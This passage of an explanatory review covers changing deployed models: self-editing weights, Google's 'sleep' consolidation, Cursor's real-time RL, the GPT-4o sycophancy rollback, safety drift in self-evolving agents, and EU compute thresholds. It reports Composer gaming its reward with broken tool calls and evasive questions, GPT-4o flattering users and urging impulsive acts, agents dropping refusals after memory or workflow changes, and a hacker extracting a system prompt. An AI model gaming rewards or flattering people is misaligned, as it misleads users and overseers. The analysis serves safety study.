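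A larger token limit might have produced the same gain with the original weights. Fan and colleagues did not try a limit above 16,384 tokens on the unseen problems, but on the 256 practice problems, raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens increased the original model's score from 18.8 to 61.7 per cent.

Raising the token limit further would probably help less, and it would not help answers caught in a loop. But loops made up only 5.6 per cent of the original model's answers to the 490 problems. Another 28 per cent ran out of tokens without repeating themselves. If just under a quarter of those reached the right answer with more tokens, the gain would match that of the best edit.

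Even so, reaching the same result by doubling the limit could add up to 5,500 tokens to the average answer, whereas the edited model needs no extra tokens. But the edit makes 48 layers forget faster, which could plausibly make the model worse at reading long documents, and Fan and colleagues tested the edit only on mathematics.

### Eight sessions from the same starting point

Fan and colleagues say that the model's accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions. They are describing a rule under which each submitted edit replaces the previous one. Every session started from the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2, and there is no evidence that their gains would add up. The rise also depends on the order of the sessions. If session 8 had come first, the same rule would have replaced a model at 63.8 per cent with one at 57.8. Accuracy rises throughout in only one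 of the six possible orders of the three edits.

An operator also could not have relied on the check to choose which edit to keep. Sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the check, but they gained 0.5 and 6.6 points respectively on the unseen problems. An operator who went by the check would have picked session 2. The average gain per session was about 1.4 points, counting the five sessions without a submitted edit as zero.

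The 6.6-point improvement (95 per cent interval 5.0 to 8.1) is very unlikely to be luck, even though it was the best of eight. The experiment does not show repeated self-improvement, which would require an edited model to run the next session and improve itself again. No replication was known by late November 2026, less than two weeks after the paper appeared.

It is also unclear how much the model's reasoning contributed. The winning edit changes one kind of setting by the same amount everywhere, and a simple automatic search could have tried many such changes. Fan and colleagues do not compare their method with such a search. Their method avoids gradients but, like training, uses practice problems with known answers to choose among possible weights. Each session had up to three hours, and the sessions that produced the largest gains ran on a single graphics processor.

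The edit fits into one sentence, unlike a LoRA file. But as with a prompt, a reader can't tell from the text what it will do on another kind of task.

### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed session on an undamaged model is hard to interpret, because there may be no simple edit that would help. Fan and colleagues therefore introduced a fault they knew could be fixed. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 unseen problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupted.

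The model first edited the earliest layers, but those edits failed. It then compared the largest entry in each matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 163 in any other. The model wrote a rule that capped every entry at 15 times the median, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others it had also identified as possibly damaged.

The repaired copy solved 33.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. The model had found the fault but misjudged how far it extended. Applying the rule to the damaged matrix alone would have given 55.0 per cent, so the unnecessary changes lowered the score by 22 points. The repair also worked on tasks not used to find it. On six sets of questions about images, accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the undamaged model.

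This is better evidence of diagnosis than the mathematics result, because the model had to find a real cause among thousands of possibilities by running its own tests. But the damaged matrix stood out, because Fan and colleagues chose noise strong enough to break the copy. In a trial on easy problems, the model had still worked almost normally with noise less than a third as strong. The repair also has little practical use in this form, because the model that did the reasoning was running on undamaged weights, which an operator could reload instead.

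### The smaller models

Three smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The one with two billion weights wrote code that mostly crashed, and described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The four-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights. In all 17 tests the model ran, the edited version solved nothing, but the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The nine-billion-weight model tested its edits on problems it already failed, so the tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5 per cent to zero.

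Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself "emerges with scale". The repair task is the best evidence for this, because each model size had one session under nearly the same conditions and only the largest model succeeded.

The comparison on healthy weights is less even. Each smaller model had one complete session, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. Under that limit, the 27-billion-parameter model also decided to withdraw its edit. All its successes came from nine further sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which made tests faster and let it run more of them. The smaller models had no sessions with the lower limit. Their mistakes suggest that faster tests would not have helped, but one session per size in a single model family is too little to show how the ability grows with model size.

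### Google's sleep phase

Researchers at Google have proposed moving what a model has recently read into its weights on a schedule, instead of asking the model to design an edit. Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented the idea in a Google Research post on 27 October 2026, based on the paper *Language Models Need Sleep* by Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026).

The design builds on a model whose parts learn at different speeds, which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) had introduced the year before in *Introducing Nested Learning*. Between the context, which changes with every token, and the fixed weights, the new design puts a chain of blocks. Block ℓ adds up the corrections from the tokens it has processed and applies them once every C_ℓ tokens:

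θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − Σ η_t ∇L(θ_ℓ; x_t)

Suppose one block updates every 1,000 tokens and another every 100,000. The first picks up new information quickly but may soon overwrite it, because it updates 100 times as often. The second is a more stable memory, so information has to move from fast blocks to slow ones before the fast ones overwrite it.

While the model is "awake", it takes in text as usual. During "sleep", it receives little or no new input and goes through two stages. The first, consolidation, activates unused weights in a slower block and uses self-distillation to train the enlarged model to reproduce what the smaller one knows, including what it has just learned. In part of this training, the smaller version writes a text, and the larger version sees only the beginning and earns a reward for how closely its continuation matches the rest. Storing the new information in its own weights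 should reduce the damage to older knowledge that SEAL suffered. The software then resets the temporary weights for reuse.

In the second stage, dreaming, the model writes practice data and trains on it. The blocks contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and the model normally sends each token to suitable ones. While dreaming, it picks some experts at random to mix knowledge from unrelated fields. According to an article in Search Engine Journal, a filter then uses the samples' gradients to select which ones to train on.

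Search Engine Journal points out that, according to Google's post, the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules set by people. The model supplies the practice data, while people decide when it sleeps, which weights it may change and what counts as a good sample. It has less freedom than the model in Fan and colleagues' experiment, which chose the tensors and the new values itself. Popular accounts still described Google's method as a model that makes itself smarter, and the paper's reference to recursive self-improvement "without human supervision" supports that description.

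Search Engine Journal reports good results on open Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights. The model learned to translate into a series of unfamiliar languages and kept almost all of its ability in the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made it forget them. Google's method also beat fine-tuning and an earlier self-editing method at learning facts from documents. However, Google had not stated how much computing a sleep cycle takes, so an operator cannot tell whether regular sleep would take less than occasional retraining. Nobody outside the team had replicated the results.

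Other researchers use the sleep metaphor for different methods. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes a model that processes its context repeatedly, stores the result in fast weights and then clears the context. The model does this extra computation before it receives a question, so it can answer in a single pass. Behrouz and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal for "sleep-time compute", in which the model summarises an earlier conversation for the next session, changing only the text it will read.

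A mistake is harder to remove once Google's method has consolidated it. Until then, the false information is in temporary memory that the software will reset. Afterwards it is part of the slow weights, and Search Engine Journal notes that removing a single fact from a model's weights without harming the rest is still unsolved. If an operator consolidated what one user had told a shared model, any error in it could reach the other users. Google's experiments did not involve that risk, because the new facts came from documents rather than conversations with users.

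## Changing a model already in use: Cursor's Composer and the GPT-4o update

When a company trains a shared model on its customers' behaviour, what some users do changes the answers that all of them get. Google's experiments avoided this risk. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains its model this way several times a day. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had to withdraw the new version within days because the model flattered people.

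### Cursor's five-hour loop

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, where the model edits files and runs commands on a practice computer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain why Cursor went further with its coding model, Composer. A simulation can copy the computer closely, but not the person who gives the instructions and judges the result. Cursor therefore applies reinforcement learning to what real customers do, in a repeating cycle:

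1. Software in the editor records how customers respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor's systems turn these responses into rewards.
3. The trainer adjusts all the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely.
4. Test suites, including the company's own CursorBench, check that the new weights are not significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint.

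The cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change more than once in a working day. The speed also keeps the training data close to the current model's behavior, which limits the distribution shift that Kumar and colleagues found in fine-tuning. People's reactions are noisy, so each update needs a very large batch.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. It reports that edits stayed in customers' code 2.28 per cent more often, customers sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the waiting time) fell by 10.3 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and it gives no baseline, number of users or margin of error. If the changes are relative and customers had kept 80 per cent of edits before, they would now keep just under 82 per cent. The first two measures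 also seem very similar to the reactions that the training rewards, and a customer may keep a faulty edit because nobody has noticed the fault yet.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

At first, Cursor left out of the training data every response in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, for instance with a malformed command to read a file. This meant that Composer could be penalised for a real attempt but not for a broken call. Suppose that an edit scores 1 if the customer keeps it and −1 if not. On a task where the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, an edit scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Training makes rejected edits less likely, and some of their probability shifts to broken calls, which aren't penalised. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

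The other fault was that Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to recognise, because a good assistant does ask a question when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so asking a question avoided any penalty for bad code. Because of a quirk in the reward, this incentive never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not caught the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

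Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such faults easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas customers with work to do are less forgiving, and each fault they expose helps the company repair the reward. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but such a reward is difficult to design. Complaints also help only when users dislike the fault. People who use a coding agent often discover bad code when the program fails, but ChatGPT's users had less chance of discovering that its praise was undeserved.

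### What GPT-4o's training rewarded

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of two accounts that the company published, attributes the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the training in more detail. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers written by people or by other models, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In the simplest form, the total reward for an answer y is a weighted sum:

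R(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

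Small changes can add up in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 1.2 points. Any one change leaves the honest answer 1.8 points ahead, so a test of that change alone would look fine. All three together put the flattering answer 0.6 points ahead, and reinforcement learning then makes it more likely with every step, even though its lead is small.

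Besides complimenting people, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This behaviour contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from the intended ones.

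### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the new version before release, and most of the results were good. Its automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but no test that could block a release measured flattery. The safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user might cause. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just changed the training to reward good ratings. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would naturally do well on these measures.

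OpenAI also had staff try each new model before launch. Some of them said the GPT-4o update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were concerned more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed this impression against good test scores and happy users and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### A new prompt on Sunday night, the old weights by Tuesday

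The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. An operator can change a deployed model's behaviour through its system prompt or its weights, and OpenAI used both. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous checkpoint, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

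The new prompt took effect quickly and, according to OpenAI, removed much of the harm, but it did not change the weights that produced the flattery. The rollback took longer but undid everything the update's training had done, including effects nobody had identified. It presumably also removed the update's improvements, since OpenAI had combined all the changes into one set of weights.

OpenAI published no data on flattery before and after either measure, so nobody outside the company can say how well each one worked. The weights may not have been the only cause, either. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its system prompt. He compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback and found differences that could have caused the flattery. If he was right, the system prompt was partly at fault from the start.

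ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the faulty version was fully deployed for three to four days. Restoring the checkpoint changed only later answers, so conversations begun over the weekend still had the flattering replies in their context.

OpenAI needed about two days of full use to recognise the fault. At its top speed, Cursor could ship nine more checkpoints in that time, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. A fault that users enjoy could therefore grow over several rounds before anyone noticed, and the last good checkpoint would be harder to identify.

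### Safety drift after self-training

Cursor and OpenAI changed their models' weights deliberately and monitored the results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to safe behaviour when agents improve themselves at tasks unrelated to safety. Some of the agents they tested changed their weights, while others changed only their memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

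To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems and then solves them. They also tested two agents trained on tasks the agents had generated themselves. Safety declined in all the models trained on their own data. When the researchers repeated the Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, the share of safe responses fell gradually. The training data contained no openly harmful material.

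SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, lost more specific habits after its self-training. It began carrying out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it stopped avoiding phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords.

Further safety training repaired only part of the damage, raising one seven-billion-weight model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below where it had started. That model was a base model, which typically has had little training in refusing requests, so it had less safe behaviour to lose than a finished chatbot. Small effects like this can arise by chance, as may have happened with the drop in refusals that Xu and colleagues could not confirm. The steady decline over 200 steps is better evidence than a single comparison.

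### Safety drift with frozen weights

The largest measured losses came from agents whose weights did not change. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent, built on a Qwen3 model with 480 billion weights, three rounds of practice at fixing software bugs. The agent summarised its experience as strategies, which the software added to its context. Shao and colleagues then asked the agent to write harmful programs. In a separate experiment, an automatic optimiser redesigned the workflow of an agent built on a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights to improve its programming.

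In the table, each cell gives the figure before the change, after it, and after Shao and colleagues added a cautionary instruction.

| What changed | Harmful requests refused | Successful harmful responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory: strategies from fixing bugs | 99.4% → 54.4% → 66.9% | 0.6% → 20.6% → 13.1% |
| Workflow: three attempts, then a combined answer | 36.3% → 5.6% → 13.1% | 54.4% → 83.1% → 77.5% |

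The memory contained advice about bugs, yet the refusal rate fell by 45 points. Working harmful code rose by less than refusals fell, because in about a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The comparison agent had no memory text, so the added length or the push to complete tasks may explain part of the drop, regardless of the strategies' content. When Shao and colleagues added a cautionary instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, the refusal rate recovered 12.5 of the 45 points.

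The workflow result concerns test-time scaling. The optimiser had settled on a harmless-looking design in which the model makes three separate attempts and a final step combines them. Shao and colleagues found that this step tended to pick the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful one. Repeated sampling alone could have a similar effect. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363 and the final step picks any answer over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do, with probability 0.363³, or about 5 per cent. The measured refusal rate was 5.6 per cent. The match may be partly luck, since attempts at the same request are not fully independent, especially at the low temperature used here. But coverage rises with more samples for harmful requests just as it does for mathematics problems, and a model that usually refuses may comply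 once in many samples.

An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent built on the same 72-billion-weight model recorded its actions and the ratings customers gave them. Its behaviour on ten test questions was stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and adopted the rule that refunds bring good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. This is a single simulated run, but the fault resembles GPT-4o's in that the agent learned to give people what they rate highly, though through its notes rather than its weights.

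Shao and colleagues then wrote such histories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, and tested seven leading 2025 models on them. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading precedent in more than 60 per cent of cases. In one case, a medical agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. Without the memory, no model did anything unsafe. A reminder to decide independently reduced the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Because the histories were designed to mislead, these rates do not measure how often real memories would mislead a model.

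A system's behaviour can therefore change even when its weights stay fixed, but an operator who notices the problem can restore the original system by deleting the memory.

### When a changed model counts as a new one

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties if a model poses a systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who changes a model takes on these duties.

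The rule depends on who makes the change. Any change the original developer makes after the large pretraining run starts counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. A developer could alter every weight and release a checkpoint every five hours without creating a new model in this sense. Throughout, the developer must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses a systemic risk, continuously assess and reduce that risk. The updated GPT-4o would have counted as the same model under these guidelines, which appeared three months after the update.

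Another company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, whether the customer or the developer counts as having modified it may depend on who controls the weights.

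This is a high bar. For many language models, training computation is roughly

C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples has 1.7 billion weights and 36 trillion tokens, which gives 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. To reach a third of that, another company would have to train the model on 12 trillion more tokens. TT-RSI's hundred updates, by comparison, generated about 95 million. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

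The threshold measures how much computation went into a change, which can be a poor guide to its effect. One of Fan and colleagues' smaller models ruined itself with an edit that involved no training. A short fine-tuning run that removed a model's refusals could also raise its risk while using very little computation. The Commission could still treat such a change as significant, since the threshold is only an indication. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the law means. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

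### What makes a developer test again

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is one way for developers of the riskiest models to show that they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires the full risk process before major decisions such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. Whether an update is significant is again a matter of judgement. OpenAI did not announce its April update in advance because it had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

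After the rollback, OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small" and tightened its release process. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is an expert's impression. It also began adding tests for flattery, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

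This procedure starts when OpenAI has a candidate for a new model, so a change of weights triggers it. OpenAI's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, addresses catastrophic and systemic risks. It applies to the covered models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. A customer who gives such a model a new memory or draws a hundred samples instead of one does not create a new candidate to test, although experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest that either change can weaken refusals.

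A developer can avoid this gap by defining its thresholds by what a system can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI research and development, clarified in April 2026, that concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. A system that crossed it through longer reasoning would matter as much as one that crossed it through new weights. But someone still has to test the system with that much reasoning to find out whether it crosses the threshold.

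### More computation without a new model

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that test-time scaling could undermine thresholds based on training. Research on the trade-off suggests that using ten times as much computation for each answer often helps as much as using three to ten times as much for pretraining. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, turns this into a rule of thumb. If training used C FLOP and each answer uses m times the normal computation, the model performs like one trained with C_eff, where

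log₁₀ C_eff = log₁₀ C + 0.7 log₁₀ m

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, uses 10,000 times as much computation per answer, it performs like a model trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, because the exponent rises to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The range in the underlying research gives 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP, all above the threshold.

The rule can fail badly for particular methods and tasks. For example, Brown and colleagues' methods of choosing an answer hardly improved after the first 100 samples. Ord acknowledges that many techniques plateau and that extra computation helps most where someone can check the solution objectively. But developers keep finding ways to use more computation, and a user can reserve it for a few important tasks. Someone who wanted help with one dangerous project could pay for 10,000 times the computation on that project alone.

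Including this computation per answer in the threshold would be awkward, because the threshold would then also depend on how people use a model. A training threshold identifies what Ord calls dangerous objects. He suggests a lower training threshold for models that developers have prepared to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

The EU's rules deal with part of the problem. Computation used to answer users' questions does not count as training, so it cannot push a model over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, although the Commission can also classify a model that way because of its capabilities. For models already in that class, the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognises that risk assessment should cover the software around the model and the computing resources available when it answers, as far as the developer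 can reasonably foresee them.

Computation used to generate answers counts if the developer trains on them. If a developer samples 100 private solutions and trains on the best ten, the European Commission says that the computation for all 100 counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. None of this computation counts when a user draws the same samples and takes a vote. The developer can also leave out the computation that trained a teacher model, so a model could gain much of its ability through distillation and stay below the threshold.

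Ord thinks generation during training could matter more, because it can be repeated. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It searched many moves ahead to find better moves than its network suggested, trained the network to predict the result of the search, then searched again with the improved network. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human professional even without searching. TT-RSI follows a similar pattern, with revision in place of search. Ord is unsure whether such a loop would take a general language model far. If it did, a company could make rapid progress internally, and the public would learn of it only when the company released the result. The Commission's guidelines partly address this for models intended for the EU market, because a developer that can foresee crossing the threshold may have to notify the Commission before training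 ends.

Cursor generates Composer's tokens to answer customers and then trains on them. The guidelines' general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If Composer were large enough for the threshold to matter, that rule would suggest counting at least some of the computation behind its ordinary answers as training.

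## What each route costs, and when training pays for itself

Whether training takes less compute than extra attempts depends mainly on how many questions the model will answer afterward, and counting arithmetic operations gives a rough estimate.

### Operations per token

To generate a token, a model with N weights multiplies each weight by some number and adds the result to a total, which takes about 2N operations. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, 2N to make the prediction and 4N to work out how to change the weights. With LoRA, the total is nearer 4N because the original weights stay fixed. In a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the weights that are active for a given token.

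The 2N figure leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the new token with every earlier one. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas that include it. If a model has L layers and represents each token as d numbers, attention over T earlier tokens adds about 4LdT operations. For a model with roughly 7 billion weights, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, attention adds as many operations as the 2N figure at about 25,000 tokens, and about four times as many at 100,000.

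Memory traffic matters even with short contexts. An A100, a common data-centre graphics processor, can do up to 312 trillion operations a second but can read only about 2 trillion bytes a second from memory. For a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, it needs about 8 milliseconds to read the weights for one token and 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Operators therefore process many requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. When few requests arrive, the hardware is mostly idle and each answer takes far more hardware time than its arithmetic requires. Training handles thousands of tokens at once and loses less time to reading weights, so in practice generating a token often takes more than a third of the hardware time needed to train on one.

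### The break-even number of answers

Let C be the one-off cost of training and Δ the extra cost per answer that training removes. After n answers, the operator has spent C and saved nΔ, so training pays for itself at

n* = C / Δ

*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same formula for a system whose one-off cost is a set of demonstrations by a stronger model.

Take a model with 8 billion weights. The operator draws five answers of 4,000 tokens to every question and takes a vote. The four extra attempts cost

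4 × 4,000 × 2 × (8 × 10⁹) = 2.56 × 10¹⁴ operations per answer

Alternatively, the operator has the model generate 100 million tokens of practice attempts and trains on them, at 2N + 6N operations per token:

10⁸ × 8 × (8 × 10⁹) = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

If one answer from the trained model is as good as the vote, training uses less total compute than voting after 25,000 answers. In general, the break-even point is 4D/t answers, where D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of extra tokens voting uses per answer. Model size, N, doesn't affect this because the compute for both training and voting is proportional to N.

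TT-RSI generated about as many tokens for only 30 AIME questions, a very long way from 25,000.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25,000 answers |
| The trained model still needs two of the four extra attempts | 50,000 |
| The trained model's answers are 8,000 tokens longer | 50,000 |
| Four training runs fail before the fifth succeeds | 125,000 |
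| Training helps with only one question in ten | 250,000 |

Training may make answers longer, as reinforcement learning did for R1-Zero. If the trained model wrote 16,000 more tokens per answer, training would save nothing, however many questions came in. Training may also save less when questions vary. If it helps with only a tenth of them, the operator can drop the extra attempts only for that tenth, and has to recognise those questions first.

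Whether training recovers its cost also depends on how long the model stays in use. At 1,000 questions a day, it takes 25 days to reach the 25,000 answers needed to break even, so an operator who replaces the model after 20 days loses money on the training. A LoRA file won't work with the next model, though a prompt written by GEPA may. In Composer's five-hour cycle, each checkpoint builds on the one before, so a useful update can still provide benefits after the next one arrives.

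A fair comparison sets training against the least extra test-time computation that gives the same gain. In *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), four revisions raised the success rate from 60.3 to 68.8 per cent, but two revisions reached 68.1 per cent with about half the extra computation. Comparing training with four revisions instead of two would make the break-even number almost 50 per cent too low.

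### A larger model or more attempts

Developers face a similar choice before pretraining, when they can plan a larger model or a smaller one that uses more compute on each answer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a model from Google's PaLM 2 family with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. Both had the same total compute for pretraining and use.

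Suppose the larger model has M times as many weights, both models train on D_pre tokens, and users will need D_inf tokens of ordinary answers over the model's life. The smaller model can then use m times the normal computation per answer, where

6N·D_pre + m·2N·D_inf = M(6N·D_pre + 2N·D_inf)

m = M + 3(M − 1)·D_pre / D_inf

Whether extra training is worthwhile depends on how heavily people will use the model. Snell and colleagues compared a small model with one 14 times larger (M = 14) at equal total compute, using three ratios of inference tokens to pretraining tokens (D_inf/D_pre). The smaller model could use 258 times its normal compute per answer at a ratio of 0.16, 63 times at 0.79, and only 16 times at 22.

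On MATH problems, the smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions and when the expected use was light, while the larger model did better on hard questions and under heavy use. Extra computation helped very little on the hardest questions, as one would expect if the smaller model almost never produces a right answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model, where extra computation per answer beats extra training only if the task is easy enough and the reward model is good.

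The smaller model's advantage is partly artificial. Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each difficulty level, and measured difficulty by drawing 2,048 samples per question. They did not count the compute for those samples, which would be about eight times the largest of the three budgets. They had also fine-tuned their models to revise answers and to judge them, because ordinary models of the time did both badly.

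Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, ask how far a developer can cut training short and make up the difference with extra samples. If training stops after a share r of the full D tokens, and each answer then costs λ times the normal amount, the saving lasts for at most

3(1 − r)D / (λ − 1)

tokens of ordinary answers. Their own version has a 6 in place of the 3, because they count a training token as six generated ones, whereas 6N and 2N give a ratio of three. Suppose the full run has 3 trillion tokens, the developer stops at 40 per cent, and answers then cost eight times as much. The saving is gone after about 770 billion tokens, or 750 million answers of 1,024 tokens. A popular service could reach that number, while a research group never would.

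In the best case, an early checkpoint of TinyLlama, a small model, matched the fully trained version on programming problems after 92 per cent less training. But the checkpoint had eight attempts at each problem and the finished model had one. The checkpoint's score was pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of the eight programs is correct, so a user would need tests to find the right one.

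In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of samples together. With a fixed amount of computation per answer, a smaller model can generate more samples. One pass through a model with 70 billion weights takes as much computation as 70 passes through a model with one billion. A common rule recommends about 20 training tokens per weight, but when they accounted for repeated sampling, the best model was much smaller and trained on far more text than the rule recommends. The models they trained this way beat those that followed the rule.

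The models tested had at most 901 million weights and the tasks were simple, so the forecasts for large models are long extrapolations. These tests also used pass@k to measure success. Some developers already train on far more data than the rule recommends, to reduce the compute needed for each answer. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives the example of Qwen2-0.5B, which was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the recommended amount.

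*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that pass@k on programming problems rises faster with k when a model has had more training. Cutting training therefore makes each extra sample less useful.

### Thinking tokens or small weight updates

A system can also change its weights for a single answer, using no more computation than it would for longer reasoning. Bansal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared the two approaches on questions about long texts.

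Long texts are difficult because of how attention works. In each layer, the model turns the current token into a query and every earlier token into a key and a value. Tokens whose keys match the query better get a larger share of the attention, and the shares add up to one. If the relevant token scores Δ higher than each of m irrelevant ones, its share is

1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ))

If the relevant token's attention score is 5 higher than each distractor's, the token gets 60 per cent of the attention among 100 distractors but only 1.5 per cent among 10,000. The model uses the same weights to generate thinking tokens, the reasoning it writes before its answer, so it has the same trouble finding the relevant passage while reasoning.

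The alternative is to change the queries. The model reads the text once, and the software stores all the keys and values. At each training step, the software picks a random stretch of 128 tokens and trains the model to predict it, updating only the matrices that produce queries. The model answers after 32 steps. Because the keys and values stay the same, the model doesn't have to read the text again. Updating all the weights would require rereading it, and Bansal and colleagues estimate that a single such step over 100,000 tokens would take as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens.

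For long texts, the two methods use the same computation when

thinking tokens ≈ 2 × steps × tokens per step

so 32 steps of 128 tokens correspond to 8,192 thinking tokens. The table shows average scores on two collections of long-text tasks for three Qwen3 models.

| Tasks and model size | Plain answer | Thinking tokens | Weight updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongBench-v2, 1.7 billion weights | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 |
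| LongBench-v2, 4 billion | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| LongBench-v2, 8 billion | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| ZeroScrolls, 1.7 billion | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| ZeroScrolls, 4 billion | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| ZeroScrolls, 8 billion | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

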